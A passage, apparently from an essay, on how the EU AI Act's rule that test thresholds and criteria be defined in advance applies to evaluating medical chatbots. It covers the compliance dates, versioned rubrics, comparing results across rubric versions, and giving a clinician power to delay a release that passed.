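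The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for uses like these, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check which date now applies to their system.

Requiring thresholds in advance makes it harder for developers to choose ones that fit their results. If a chatbot gives safe advice in 91% of emergencies, a developer who hasn't yet set a threshold may be tempted to choose 90%. The same chatbot would miss a threshold of 95% set before the test. But the Act doesn't require a physician to choose the threshold, so a provider could define one in advance and still define it badly. A regulator could object that the threshold doesn't suit the system's purpose.

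Numbered versions can resolve much of the apparent conflict between the requirement and criteria drift. Simpson and colleagues handle their legal rules in a similar way. Each set stays fixed while it is in use, and any changed version has to pass the experts' tests again. A team could likewise use version 1 of a rubric for an entire test and version 2 for the next. Both versions would be "prior defined" for the tests in which they were used, and Article 9 doesn't require a provider to keep the same metrics forever.

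New versions of the criteria make it harder to compare results over time, though. Suppose a chatbot fails 12% of its conversations under version 1. The developers try to improve it, the experts add criteria, and the new chatbot fails 15% under version 2. The team can compare the two chatbots by regrading the old conversations with version 2. If 18% of them fail, the new chatbot is probably better and the new criteria are stricter. The 18% should not replace the original 12%, because the experts wrote version 2 after reading those conversations.

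A more serious problem arises when a system passes version 1 but the experts discover a dangerous failure that the rubric doesn't mention. Changing the rubric and failing the system would break the rule that the criteria come first, but releasing the system would put users at risk. The organisation can avoid both by separating the test result from the decision to release. The report should record that the system passed version 1, but the organisation can give a named clinician the power to delay the release until the developers have fixed the fault and the system has passed version 2 on new cases.

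A clinician who has a late change of mind should be able to block a system that passed, but not release one that failed without a new test. If experts could release failed systems this way, the threshold would offer little protection.
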